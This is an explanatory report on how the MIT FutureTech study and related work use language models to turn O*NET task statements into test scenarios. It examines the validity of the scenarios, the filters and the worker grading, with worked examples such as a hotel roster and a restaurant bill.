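# Work scenarios written by language models as tests of AI capability: how they are generated and how valid they are

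## What a task scenario is and what a score on it is taken to show

A task scenario is a short, invented work situation that researchers give an AI model to test whether it can do part of someone's job. It ends with a request for a piece of work, such as a staff roster or a training plan. People with experience of the job, or other models, grade the answer. In a growing number of studies, a language model writes the scenario from an official one-sentence description of the task. Researchers use the scores to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do and how fast that share is rising.

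The table shows one such description and, in condensed form, a scenario that the language model GPT-5 wrote from it.

| Task statement | Task scenario |
|---|---|
| "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts." | A 150-room hotel expects to be 92% full from Friday to Sunday. The manager may use at most 760 hours of labour. Of 14 housekeepers, two will be absent on Saturday and one is a trainee who has to work alongside a colleague. Saturday also brings a late linen delivery and an evening wedding, and one guest lift is out of order. Nobody may work more than 10 hours in a shift or rest less than 12 hours between shifts. Write the roster, with duty notes and a short justification. |

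Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) print this pair with two models' answers in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They work at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and call a task scenario a "task instance". The better answer lists every shift, and its hours add up to 514, well within the limit. The worse one gives headcounts per shift and states that the roster stays within 760 hours, but doesn't show the sum. The worker who graded this answer found it confusing and noted missing steps.

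### Where the task statements come from

The task statement in the table comes from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET divides the American labour market into 1,016 occupations and holds detailed data on 923 of them. The August 2026 release contains 18,838 task statements, or about 20 per occupation, according to *Task Statements*, O*NET's description of the data file. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation.

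Workers supply most of the evidence about which tasks matter. O*NET samples workplaces, then employees within them. For occupations that are small, new or hard to find this way, it recruits experts with at least five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor. O*NET's *Establishment Work Activities Questionnaire* (2025) lists 29 tasks in its version for registered nurses, including "Maintain accurate, detailed reports and records" and "Hand items to surgeons during operations." A nurse marks whether each task is relevant to the job. If it is, the nurse rates how often it comes up, on a seven-point scale from once a year or less to hourly or more, and how important it is, on a five-point scale. The nurse can also write in up to five tasks that the list lacks.

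O*NET adds an occupation to its database once it has received at least 15 usable questionnaires of each of three types. All three types include the same task questions, so a task rating from sampled workers is based on answers from at least 45 people. O*NET classifies a task as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5, and as "supplemental" otherwise. It removes tasks whose relevance falls below a cut-off, which rose from 10% to 25% with release 29.0 (O*NET, *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*).

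This gives a test of AI at work something that most tests of AI lack, a list of an occupation's tasks that people in that occupation have checked. But O*NET designs its survey to tell occupations apart, and accepts that it will miss some differences between the same job in different industries. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) cites a 2024 National Academy of Sciences report for the judgement that task measurement "needs substantial work" and that the survey data change slowly. The August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, under a quarter of the total (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026).

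O*NET has begun to use language models for other parts of the database. In *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Basic Interest Ratings* (Liu, Putka and colleagues, 2026), models first rated the activities that people in each occupation are likely to enjoy, and the team then checked those ratings against a smaller set of expert ratings. The new task ratings still came from workers and experts. This matters because a model-written scenario based on a model-written task list would rest on very little human evidence.

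### Why researchers have a model write the scenarios

A task statement alone cannot serve as a test. A model told only to assign duties and schedule shifts has no workers to assign. It can give general advice or make up a workplace, but if each model makes up its own, each solves a different and possibly easier problem. The grader would also have nothing to check the answer against. In the hotel example, the 760-hour limit exposes the weak roster. A scenario supplies these facts, and researchers usually want it to be self-contained, meaning it includes all the information needed to answer it.

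People can write such material, and for some benchmarks (standard sets of test items on which researchers compare models) they do. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, offers 1,320 expert-written tasks in 44 occupations, while Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 generate a pool of 69,216 scenarios, six for each of 11,536 task statements. Cost explains much of the difference, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe their own benchmark as expensive to build and run. A generated test is also easier to keep current, because researchers can run the same prompt again after a new O*NET release, whereas they would have to recruit experts again to update an expert-written benchmark. Generation can also cover occupations for which nobody has yet paid experts to write tasks.

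Generating scenarios with a language model saves the cost of writing them, but people still have to judge the scenarios and the answers. The MIT study pays workers to do this. By July 2026, its results covered 12,078 scenarios for 6,648 task statements, so they did not yet include most of the pool.

### From a task statement to a claim about a job

Suppose a model does well on the hotel roster and thousands of similar scenarios, and a researcher concludes that AI can do a certain share of an occupation's work. That conclusion depends on a chain of five inferences.

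| Link | In the hotel example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts" | The list of statements is out of date or leaves out part of the job |
| Scenario | One weekend at one hotel | The situation is untypical, or easier than most |
| Answer | A roster in plain text | The model receives every fact at once, while a manager has to gather them |
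| Grade | A worker's rating of the roster | The worker rewards a neat layout and overlooks a shift that nobody covers |
| Claim about the occupation | "AI can do this share of the job" | Good scores on scenarios do not carry over to real workplaces, or the tested tasks are a small part of the job |

Designers of psychological and educational tests have names for the evidence that bears on each link. Content validity is how well a test's items cover the work it is meant to represent, and it concerns the task statements and the scenarios. The MIT group collects grades on at most two scenarios per task statement, so at most two situations represent every kind of roster that people in the occupation draw up. Two scenarios are too few to represent a single task well, but this is less of a problem for an average over thousands of tasks, provided the scenarios are not all biased in the same direction.

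Ecological validity is how closely the conditions under which the model answers resemble those in which the work is done. Mertens and colleagues concede that self-contained scenarios necessarily exclude some work, such as tasks that require opening and editing files or repeated exchanges with other people. A real hotel manager would learn about the two absences from phone calls on Saturday morning, perhaps after the roster has been posted.

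A grade has construct validity to the extent that it reflects the ability it is said to measure. In the MIT study, workers rate each answer from 1 to 9, and a 7 or higher means that a hypothetical manager could use it without edits. The rating should reflect skill at the task, but other factors can affect it. For instance, the researchers told every model to stay within 700 words, which they acknowledge may have lowered scores on tasks that call for a longer answer.

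The last link needs criterion evidence, meaning evidence that test scores correlate with an outside measure of real performance. For rosters, this could be a finding that the models with the highest scenario scores also produce the schedules that real hotels have to correct least. Because no hotel has used the roster a model writes for a scenario, a worker's favourable opinion of it cannot replace this evidence.

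Even with such evidence, the claim has to match the tasks in the test. Mertens and colleagues report that answers were usable without edits in 69.0% of cases for installation, maintenance and repair occupations, and in 49.8% for legal ones. The study covers only tasks with a substantial written component, which leaves out most of what a mechanic does, so these figures don't show that AI is closer to replacing mechanics than lawyers. Mertens and colleagues say that their results do not extend to all human work.

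### How AI benchmarks in general measure up

Weak links of this kind are common in AI testing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with the help of a language model, then had 29 experts code those that remained. They treat construct validity as the overarching idea and other kinds of validity as ways of assessing it. Their "predictive validity" is closest to what this report calls criterion evidence; they use "criterion validity" only for agreement with other tests of similar abilities.

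They found that 12.3% of the benchmarks used only items from datasets that were easy to obtain, and only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Language models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks, so the practice was already widespread before anyone applied it to thousands of O*NET tasks.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query to answer a user's question. Another 32.3% used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people on a mock website, and 40.7% contained tasks that researchers had constructed for the benchmark. A benchmark could fall into more than one group. Only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. Another 119 made no such comparison, but the reviewers coded their benchmarks as realistic in themselves.

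These numbers are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released outside the conferences. Still, the shortage of comparisons with real settings is too large for coding errors to explain.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define what they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, and draw a representative set of items. They should disclose the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for contamination, in which test items or close variants appear in a model's training data. They should also compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the score supports the claim. For large or automatically generated sets,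 Bean and colleagues add that benchmark authors should verify the quality and relevance of every item. Drawing a representative set is easier for scenarios built on O*NET, since the database provides a defined list of tasks to sample from, but checking every item is harder when there are 69,216 of them.

### Exposure ratings

Before researchers began to test models on work scenarios, a common way to estimate AI's reach into an occupation was to rate its "exposure". A person or a language model reads the task statement and judges whether AI could save a worker time on it. Mertens and colleagues cite Eloundou and colleagues (2024) as the leading example, with a threshold of a 50% time saving. In the chain, an exposure rating goes straight from the task statement to the claim about the occupation, because no model attempts the task and there is no answer to grade. *Indexing the Impact of AI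 within the O*NET System*, a review on O*NET's site, warns against relying only on expert judgement, job advertisements or usage data to measure AI's impact.

Exposure ratings still appear in the newer studies. Mertens and colleagues chose which tasks to test by having GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model would save on each one at equal quality. They told GPT-4 to take into account technology that might reach the market within the next 12 to 24 months, so the rating is partly a forecast. They kept the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, with an estimated saving of more than 10%. They excluded the other 7,018 based on GPT-4's estimate alone, without having any model attempt them.

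## Writing a scenario from an occupation and a task statement

GPT-5 wrote six scenarios for each task statement that passed GPT-4's screen, then checked its own work. The table shows how many statements Mertens and colleagues had left after each step.

| Step | What happens | Task statements left |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Mertens and colleagues take the task statements in O*NET release 29.2 | 18,786 |
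| Screening | GPT-4 estimates how much time a text-only model would save a worker | 11,768 |
| Generation | GPT-5 writes six scenarios per statement | 11,768 |
| Filtering | GPT-5 applies three filters and replaces scenarios that fail, in up to ten rounds | 11,536 |

In the last step, 232 statements dropped out because GPT-5 could not produce enough scenarios that passed. The paper also gives the final number of statements as 11,538, but only 11,536 is consistent with the pool of 69,216 scenarios.

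GPT-4's screen removed 37% of the statements, and the filters removed only 2% of the rest. So GPT-5 nearly always turns a task that passes the screen into a request for text, even if the task involves little writing. GPT-4 had sorted the statements into five bands by expected time saving, and Mertens and colleagues kept the upper four. The lowest band they kept, with a saving of 10% to 25%, covers tasks where a model helps only with minor parts. The example in the screening prompt is a scientific experiment in which the model helps to document the protocol. A text scenario for that task is likely to cover the documentation and leave out the experiment.

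Another difference is that the screen measures how much time a model's help would save, whereas the test measures whether the model's answer is usable without the worker. A task can therefore enter the test because a model speeds up a small part of it, even though the model then has to complete the scenario alone.

### The rules for GPT-5

The generation prompt tells GPT-5 that it holds a certain job and is responsible for a certain task. The only details it gives about the work are the occupation title and the task statement. The rest of the prompt consists of rules, which seem to be needed because simple prompts can produce little more than a rephrased task statement. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) reports that this happened often in a similar pipeline built at Stanford.

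The table lists the main rules, the problem each rule prevents and the rule's likely drawback. The drawbacks are inferred from the wording, because Mertens and colleagues do not report removing individual rules from the prompt to test their effects.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One coherent situation | A string of unrelated small questions | Scenarios leave out interruptions and deciding which job comes first |
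| Technical detail only if essential | Numbers and jargon added for show | The tested model seldom has to work out which facts matter |
| Difficulty suited to an experienced worker | Beginners' questions | Routine work is scarce, though it may fill most of the day |
| Education and training level usual for the job | Academic demands on, say, a waiter | GPT-5 has to guess the level from the job title |
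| Plain language for manual and vocational jobs | Terms that the workers would not use | Scenarios may understate what skilled trades have to know |
| No exam-style or academic framing | Questions that nobody would ask at work | Fewer scenarios have a single right answer that a grader can check |
| At most 150 words | Tired or careless graders | There is no room for the documents that work often starts from |
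| Clear layout, with lists for multiple conditions | Misreadings | The request doubles as a checklist for the answer |
| Professional and positive content | Offensive or dangerous material | Conflict, abuse and crime may be missing from jobs that deal with them daily |

The 150-word limit probably shapes the scenarios more than any other rule. For comparison, one generated assignment for a mechanical engineer in *WorkGenesis* (2026) comes with 12 reference files, including drawings, spreadsheets and three safety booklets. GPT-5 can only summarise such material within the limit, so the tested model starts from facts GPT-5 has already selected as relevant, although selecting them is a large part of many jobs.

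GPT-5 writes dense lists to fit in enough detail. One scenario asks for a status presentation on a delayed software project. After the facts, it lists what the slides need: traffic-light ratings, a one-page overview of risks and issues, the decisions the customer has to make, and an explanation of why two departments report different progress. A real customer might just ask for an update and rely on the project manager to know what to include. GPT-5 follows the rule on difficulty by choosing a problem for an experienced worker, but the list it writes to follow the rule on layout includes some of what such a worker would know without being told.

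Another rule, meant to produce variety, requires each scenario to include at least one perspective that suits the job, such as a technical, procedural or interpersonal one. But the prompt asks for one scenario at a time and contains nothing about the other five for the same task, so the rules allow all six rosters for "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts" to be for hotels.

The instruction that GPT-5 avoid exam-style designs conflicts with the opening lines of its prompt, which call for a scenario "testing the respondent's advanced knowledge and practical expertise". The prompt for the tested models contains nearly the same phrase, which identifies the task as a test. A hotel manager asking for a roster wouldn't include such a phrase. The phrase may encourage a model to display its knowledge, for example by adding a section on compliance, when a short and usable roster would do.

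The instructions on length don't match either. GPT-5 has to write scenarios that allow a good answer in no more than three pages, or about 1,500 words at 500 words a page, but the tested models may use only 700. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the limit rarely mattered because 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words. That is weak evidence, since a model given the limit will write a shorter answer to begin with. The mismatch is greatest for long tasks. One scenario requires a nine-month programme to develop future leaders at a manufacturing firm, with selection criteria, a curriculum, coaching, job rotations, a measurement plan and a plan for risks. The worker who assessed it put this at about a week's work, and a model can only sketch each part in 700 words.

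### A restaurant bill

O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes" as a task for waiters and waitresses, along with duties such as taking orders, collecting payments and clearing tables. GPT-5 turned this task statement into a scenario set at 5:45 p.m., in which the payment system has just failed and a table of five needs three handwritten bills.

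Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%. Starters are half price until 6 p.m. The manager has waived the charge for the nachos, so they aren't taxed. Guests 1 and 2 share a bill, guest 3 pays alone and has a $15 gift card, and guests 4 and 5 share a bill. The first and last bills each include half of a calamari starter with a menu price of $12.

The calamari is the difficult item because its price has to be halved twice. The early-evening discount halves it to $6, and splitting that between the two bills puts $3 on each.

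| | Guests 1 and 2 | Guest 3 | Guests 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Burger $14, pasta $16, calamari $3: $33.00 | Salmon $22, nachos $0: $22.00 | Calamari: $3.00 |
| Tax on food (8%) | $2.64 | $1.76 | $0.24 |
| Alcohol | Two cocktails: $22.00 | None | Beer: $6.00 |
| Tax on alcohol (10%) | $2.20 | None | $0.60 |
| Gift card | None | −$15.00 | None |
| **Total** | **$59.84** | **$8.76** | **$9.84** |

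Mertens and colleagues print one answer with these totals and one without. The faulty answer lists half a calamari at $6 on both bills and labels it as half price. The two portions together cost $12, the full menu price, so the guests get no discount. With tax, the mistake adds $3.24 to each bill. Guests 1 and 2 pay $63.08 instead of $59.84, and guests 4 and 5 pay $13.08 instead of $9.84. Guest 3 had no calamari and pays the right amount.

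One strength of the scenario as a test item is that it has one right answer, so anyone with a calculator can find the mistake. But it also resembles an arithmetic problem from a school exam, despite the rule against such problems. A waiter will rarely meet a failed payment system, a timed discount, a waived dish, a gift card, two tax rates and a three-way split at the same table. GPT-5 also wrote twice that the nachos carry no tax, which removes one chance to make a mistake. On a normal evening, the payment system does the sums and the waiter remembers who ordered what and who is paying for whom, but the scenario supplies all of those details.

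### The three filters

GPT-5 applies each filter with a separate prompt and returns a verdict, its reasoning and a confidence level.

The first filter rejects scenarios that require more than text, such as physical action, contact with the outside world, audio, or video. One example in the prompt is a request to send an email invitation, which fails because a text-only model can draft the email but can't send it.

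The second filter is for missing information. GPT-5 rejects a scenario if the text explicitly refers to material that isn't there and a model could not give a coherent answer without it. Facts that a model could know from training or find online don't count as missing. A scenario that needs a staff list can therefore pass if it never mentions the list. The hotel scenario, for instance, includes staff numbers for housekeeping and the front desk but none for maintenance or security. The model with the better answer made up an engineer, a technician, a runner and two security officers, so its answer would work only in a hotel that had those staff. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), by contrast, omits important details from some of its generated scenarios on purpose, so that the model has to ask for them.

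In the third filter, GPT-5 estimates how much of the O*NET task the scenario covers, choosing one of six ranges from 0–10% to 90–100%. It is instructed to give a much lower estimate if the scenario involves only planning or writing and the task consists mainly of action or direct support. In the prompt's example, a home health aide's task is to help clients bathe, eat and dress, and a request to write a procedure for helping clients eat covers 0–10% of it. Mertens and colleagues say only that a scenario must cover "a meaningful portion" of the task to pass, and do not state which range is enough.

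All three prompts have the same flaw in their output format. They require GPT-5 to reason step by step before it decides, but to print the verdict before the reasoning. A language model writes its answer in order, so the printed reasoning can only justify a verdict already written. The harm may be small, because GPT-5 can reason in hidden text before it starts to answer.

When a scenario fails, GPT-5 writes another. The generation prompt doesn't include the reason the last attempt failed, so each attempt appears to be independent. More attempts give the filters more chances to pass a scenario wrongly, but how much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that a task cannot be represented in text, and that the filters wrongly pass one in 20 of its scenarios at random. Over ten attempts, the chance of a wrong pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for each of the six scenarios that the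 task needs. The chance of six wrong passes is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, so the task would almost certainly be dropped. Random mistakes are therefore a minor problem, but if the filters regularly accept a certain kind of wording, ten attempts give GPT-5 many chances to produce it.

### Describing the work instead of doing it

Such wording includes requests to explain how one would do a task. The clearest example comes from the task statement "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class."

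In GPT-5's scenario, a student comes to evening office hours with a 1,200-word literature essay due the next day. The thesis is vague, some quotations lack an introduction, some passages may be too close to their sources, and the citations are inconsistent. The student has dyslexia and likes structured outlines and colour-coded comments. The tested model has to outline exactly how it will do six things in a 30-minute video call, including checking the draft against the marking criteria, leading a close reading of one stanza, correcting two references and writing a checklist for revision.

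The scenario contains no draft, marking criteria, stanza or references. The essay alone is eight times as long as the 150-word limit. The model therefore can only explain how it would correct the references, or make some up and correct those. Of the six items, the student could use only the checklist, which the model has to base on a one-sentence summary of the essay's faults.

The first two filters don't stop such a scenario, because an outline is text and a model can write a coherent outline of a tutoring session without having seen the essay. The third filter should have stopped it, because helping a student is direct support, and an outline of how to help is much like the home health aide's written procedure, which covers 0–10% of the task. Either GPT-5 gave the tutoring scenario a higher rating, or a low rating was enough to pass.

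The same thing happened to "Train people in computer system use". GPT-5 turned it into a request to design a session, with a quick-reference guide and a short quiz, for 25 office workers whose company is changing its login system. The answer that Mertens and colleagues present as the good one has a detailed timetable, but it includes neither the guide nor the quiz and only tells the trainer to send out links to them. The trainer would still have to write both and then do the training.

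Of the six scenarios in the paper's appendices, only these two replace the work with a plan. In the other four, the main product is a document anyway: a bill, a roster, a set of slides and a development programme. Six examples that the researchers picked as illustrations cannot show how common the problem is among 69,216 scenarios. The verb in the task statement is probably a good guide to which scenarios have it, because preparing, writing and devising usually end in a document, while assisting, training, supervising and negotiating usually don't.

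There is some evidence that a model can describe a task well without doing it well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they often failed when they had to recognise, produce or edit an example. These models are old by now, and defining a concept is simpler than planning a lesson. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related gap in AI agents, which are models that act over several steps. The study estimated what agents knew from their own reports and from their internal states. Information that the agents needed was often more reliably present in these than in their actions. Neither study involved tutoring or training, but both are reasons not to treat a good plan as a sample of good work.

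GPT-5 could have avoided part of the problem within the same word limit. A scenario could include 80 words of the student's essay, with a badly placed quotation and a faulty reference, and ask for the teacher's comments. The model being tested would then do a small piece of real tutoring, and a grader could check whether it had corrected the reference properly. A single written scenario still can't reproduce the conversation in which a teacher notices that the student hasn't understood and tries another explanation, because that requires a second speaker.

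Wan and colleagues handle partial tasks more openly. They have GPT-5-mini play a worker with an invented employer, job title and length of experience. An interviewer asks this worker for a chatbot prompt that saved 90–100% of the time on a task. GPT-5.2, a more capable model, then checks whether someone in the occupation would do what the prompt describes and whether a chatbot could answer it. If the prompt fails, the interviewer keeps asking for prompts that saved less time until one passes. A task that a chatbot can't do in full therefore yields a prompt for part of it, and the claimed time saving roughly indicates how large that part is. No real worker used the prompt, so this figure is only as accurate as GPT-5-mini's estimate, but it is more informative than a filter that only accepts or rejects.

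### Which tasks end up in the test

Screening by expected usefulness affects the pool most, and it probably makes the test's success rates higher than they would be across all O*NET tasks. Workers found 60% of the answers usable without edits. If models could do none of the excluded tasks, the rate for all 18,786 tasks would be about 38% (0.60 × 11,768 ÷ 18,786), counting every task equally. That assumption is extreme, because GPT-4 will have excluded some tasks that today's models can do.

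It is hard to tell how many tasks the MIT FutureTech screen wrongly excluded. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) criticises the well-known exposure ratings that GPT-4 produced in 2023 because they come from one model's prior associations, not from evidence about the task or about current AI systems. The MIT FutureTech screen has the same weakness. In the paper, seven newer models rated the same tasks, and most of the disagreement with the 2023 ratings concerned tasks where AI would help only in combination with software that does not yet exist. Mertens and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they used only GPT-4's ratings for a text-only model, and not its separate ratings for a model connected to other software or a model that also handles images and sound. As a result, the test leaves out tasks for which a model needs ordinary software tools or has to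 look at a picture.

The age of the screening model matters too. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compares exposure scores from eight models. The models agreed only moderately and disagreed most about administrative and clerical work, and older models gave lower scores. Mertens and colleagues describe GPT-4 as OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, although the screening prompt already mentions its successor, GPT-4o. A newer model would probably have kept more tasks.

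On the other hand, the low threshold of 10% makes the screen less sensitive to the choice of model. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated tasks by how well AI could learn them. Each gave a score of zero to between 42.8% and 43.9% of tasks, and they differed mainly in how high they scored the rest. Such models therefore agree most near the bottom of the scale, where the threshold is, though similar shares don't prove that they gave zeros to the same tasks.

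The screen may also have kept too many tasks. Wan and colleagues compared ratings based on a fixed rubric, which the MIT screen used, with a method in which a model plays a worker and estimates the time saved at each step of a task. With the rubric, 68.7% of occupations had estimated time savings above 25% on at least half of their tasks, compared with 46.6% with the step-by-step method. The generous rubric would lead the screen to keep more tasks, while the old model would lead it to keep fewer, and both methods rely on a model's estimates. A direct check would be to have models attempt a few hundred of the excluded tasks.

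Requiring text output and complete information excludes few task statements, but it changes the work that the remaining ones represent. For example, an auditor has to find out which records are missing, but the scenario provides a list of them, which probably makes it easier than the real work.

Using one model as both writer and filter adds another bias. If GPT-5 classifies an outline of a tutoring session as a fair example of tutoring, it will write such scenarios and then approve them. Wan and colleagues reduce this risk by using a stronger model as the checker, but both models come from OpenAI and may share the same biases. GPT-5 is also one of the 41 models evaluated on the MIT test, so it may have an advantage on a test it wrote itself, which is called self-preference.

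In the MIT pipeline, Mertens and colleagues do not remove scenarios for being too easy or too hard, though such filtering is common elsewhere. *OccuBench* (2026), another generated test of professional tasks, drops items that models always or never solve. This makes it easier to tell models apart, but the average score then depends on the selection and can't be used to estimate how much work AI can do.

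MIT Sloan describes the test as consisting of "representative, real-world workplace tasks". The task statements are real, but GPT-4 chose which ones to use and GPT-5 made up the situations. A worker first sees a scenario just before grading the answers to it, and can then reject it as unrealistic or unrepresentative.

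## What workers said about the scenarios and the answers

In the MIT survey, people who had done the job judged both the scenarios and the answers. Mertens and colleagues recruited them between September 2025 and July 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. The workers rated 60% of the answers as good enough to use without edits. By their ratings, models did only slightly worse on tasks that take a person days than on tasks that take minutes.

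### How the survey worked

Participants had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on Prolific, and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. The experience requirement excluded 13.7% of the people who tried to take part. Participants picked a task from a list for their occupation and read a scenario for it. They had to confirm that they understood the scenario and that it was realistic and representative of the task; otherwise, the survey showed them another. Scenarios that a worker judged unrealistic or unrepresentative were permanently removed from the pool.

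The worker then read five answers to the scenario, each from a different model, and rated them from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see them. The researchers did not tell workers that models had written the answers.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Needs edits or has to be redone | 40.0% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
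| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

After rating the answers, participants estimated how long the task would take a person. They also said whether they knew enough about the task to judge the answers, and the researchers excluded those who said they did not.

The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because it failed quality control. They excluded people who failed more than one of four attention checks, rushed through the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible durations or rated all the answers nearly alike. The last rule may have removed some honest workers who thought all five answers were good. The checks were not very strict, since 41% of the remaining ratings come from people who failed one attention check. But their ratings give almost the same results as those of people who failed none, so this kind of careless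 reading probably didn't affect the findings much.

The final sample has 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios, which cover 6,648 task statements. The answers came from 41 models dating from June 2023 to August 2025. Workers gave five ratings per sitting, which makes 12,169 sittings, barely more than the number of scenarios. Nearly every scenario therefore had a single judge, who decided whether it was realistic and then graded all five answers. The survey can't show how often a second worker would have agreed.

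### What a worker can and cannot confirm

Mertens and colleagues do not report what share of the scenarios workers rejected, only that no task lost all six of its scenarios. That allows a rough estimate. If workers had rejected 30% of scenarios at random, about five of the 6,648 tasks (0.3⁶, or 0.07%) would have lost all six. Since none did, the share was probably below 30%.

A low rejection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because workers who rejected a scenario had to read another before continuing. The workers' check is still more useful than GPT-5's own filters, since the workers have done the job and had no part in writing the scenarios. It should remove situations that make no sense in the occupation.

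The survey can't show that the scenarios as a set represent the job. A waiter may well accept the restaurant bill scenario as realistic, because payment systems do fail. But the waiter sees only one scenario and can't know whether the payment system also fails in the other five. If it does, six waiters could each approve one scenario even though the set misrepresents how waiters prepare bills. This argument is based on the survey's design, and nobody has yet measured how large the problem is.

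Researchers could measure it by showing experienced workers all the scenarios for their occupation and asking what is missing and what comes up too often. Participants in the survey already reported how difficult each task was and how often it came up in their job, but the published results use neither answer. Weighting the scenarios by frequency would at least show whether models do better on daily work or on rare tasks.

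Another source of bias is that participants chose which task to judge, so the survey probably favours tasks that many people know well. In the preliminary version from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues wrote that white-collar work was over-represented, and that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate. The July sample is much larger but covers only 58% of the tasks in the pool. Farming, fishing and forestry together have 175 ratings, from about 35 sittings.

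### How good the answers were

The success rate of 60% is an average over all 41 models, including small and outdated ones such as Llama 2 7B. The best models did better, and their success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The survey includes no model released after August 2025, so even the higher figure is out of date.

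The gap between strong and weak models is surprisingly small. For a task of median length, the fitted success rate is 64% for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and 56% for smaller ones. The smaller group includes some good recent models, such as GPT-5-mini, but also one with only a billion parameters. Perhaps most models can write an adequate answer to a 150-word scenario, or the ratings may be noisy, which would make all models look more alike. Having a second worker grade a few hundred of the same answers would help distinguish these explanations.

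The table compares the two versions of the study.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | More than 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Data excluded | 34.6% | 43.0% |
| Usable without edits, all jobs | 60% | 60% |
| Usable without edits, legal | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Usable without edits, installation, maintenance and repair | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| Drop in success rate when a task takes ten times as long | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
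| Forecast for most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The overall rate didn't change, but the gap between the best and worst groups of occupations shrank from 26 points to 19. The extreme values in March came from small samples. The figure for installation, maintenance and repair, for example, came from 120 ratings made in 24 sittings.

### Why manual jobs score highest

Models do better at repair work than at legal work, which seems odd because legal work consists largely of text. *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, an Axios article (2026) on the March version, explains that AI can take over the administrative parts of manual work, such as troubleshooting and documentation.

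GPT-4's screening results support this explanation. The screen kept 29% of tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, compared with 85% in legal occupations. The last column of the table shows what the success rate would be if models failed every task the screen removed, with all tasks counted equally.

| Occupations | Tasks kept by the screen | Success rate on tested tasks | Success rate if models fail all removed tasks |
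|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Production | 26% | 67.9% | 18% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 69.0% | 20% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Management | 91% | 56.0% | 51% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |

The last column gives only a lower bound, but it reverses the ranking. The pattern also holds across all of the survey's 22 occupation groups. The success rate was at least 64.8% in each of the 11 groups where the screen kept less than two-thirds of the tasks, and at most 63.9% in each of the other 11.

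There are two likely reasons for this split. The paperwork in a manual job may be simpler than the documents lawyers and engineers write, or lawyers and engineers may judge documents more strictly, since a flawed contract can cost a client a lot of money. The survey can't separate these explanations because workers graded answers only for their own occupation. Mertens and colleagues limit their findings to tasks with a substantial written component, so the success rates don't rank whole jobs.

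### How success depends on the length of the task

Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the success rate to the time a task takes a person. The curve is logistic, which means that it is a straight line when success is expressed in log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. The fitted equation is

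log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time in minutes).

| Time for a person | log₁₀(time) | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 2 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 3 | 0.21 | 55% |

The paper does not state the unit of time next to the equation, but only minutes fit the data. For the median task, which takes 2.75 hours (165 minutes), the equation gives 60% if time is in minutes, the same as the overall average, and 71% if time is in hours.

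The slope of −0.27 is small. A task that takes 100 times as long has a success rate only 13 percentage points lower. Part of this effect comes from differences between occupations. When the researchers compared only tasks within the same occupation and accounted for participants' backgrounds, the slope shrank to −0.17.

The slope was −0.31 in March, and a change in the survey probably explains most of the difference. Participants saw the models' answers in a fixed order until early February 2026 and in random order after that. The slope is −0.36 for the fixed order and −0.24 for the random order. Fixed-order ratings made up 75% of the data in March but 21% in July. Random order is the better method, so the flatter slope is more reliable.

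### The steeper curve for software tasks

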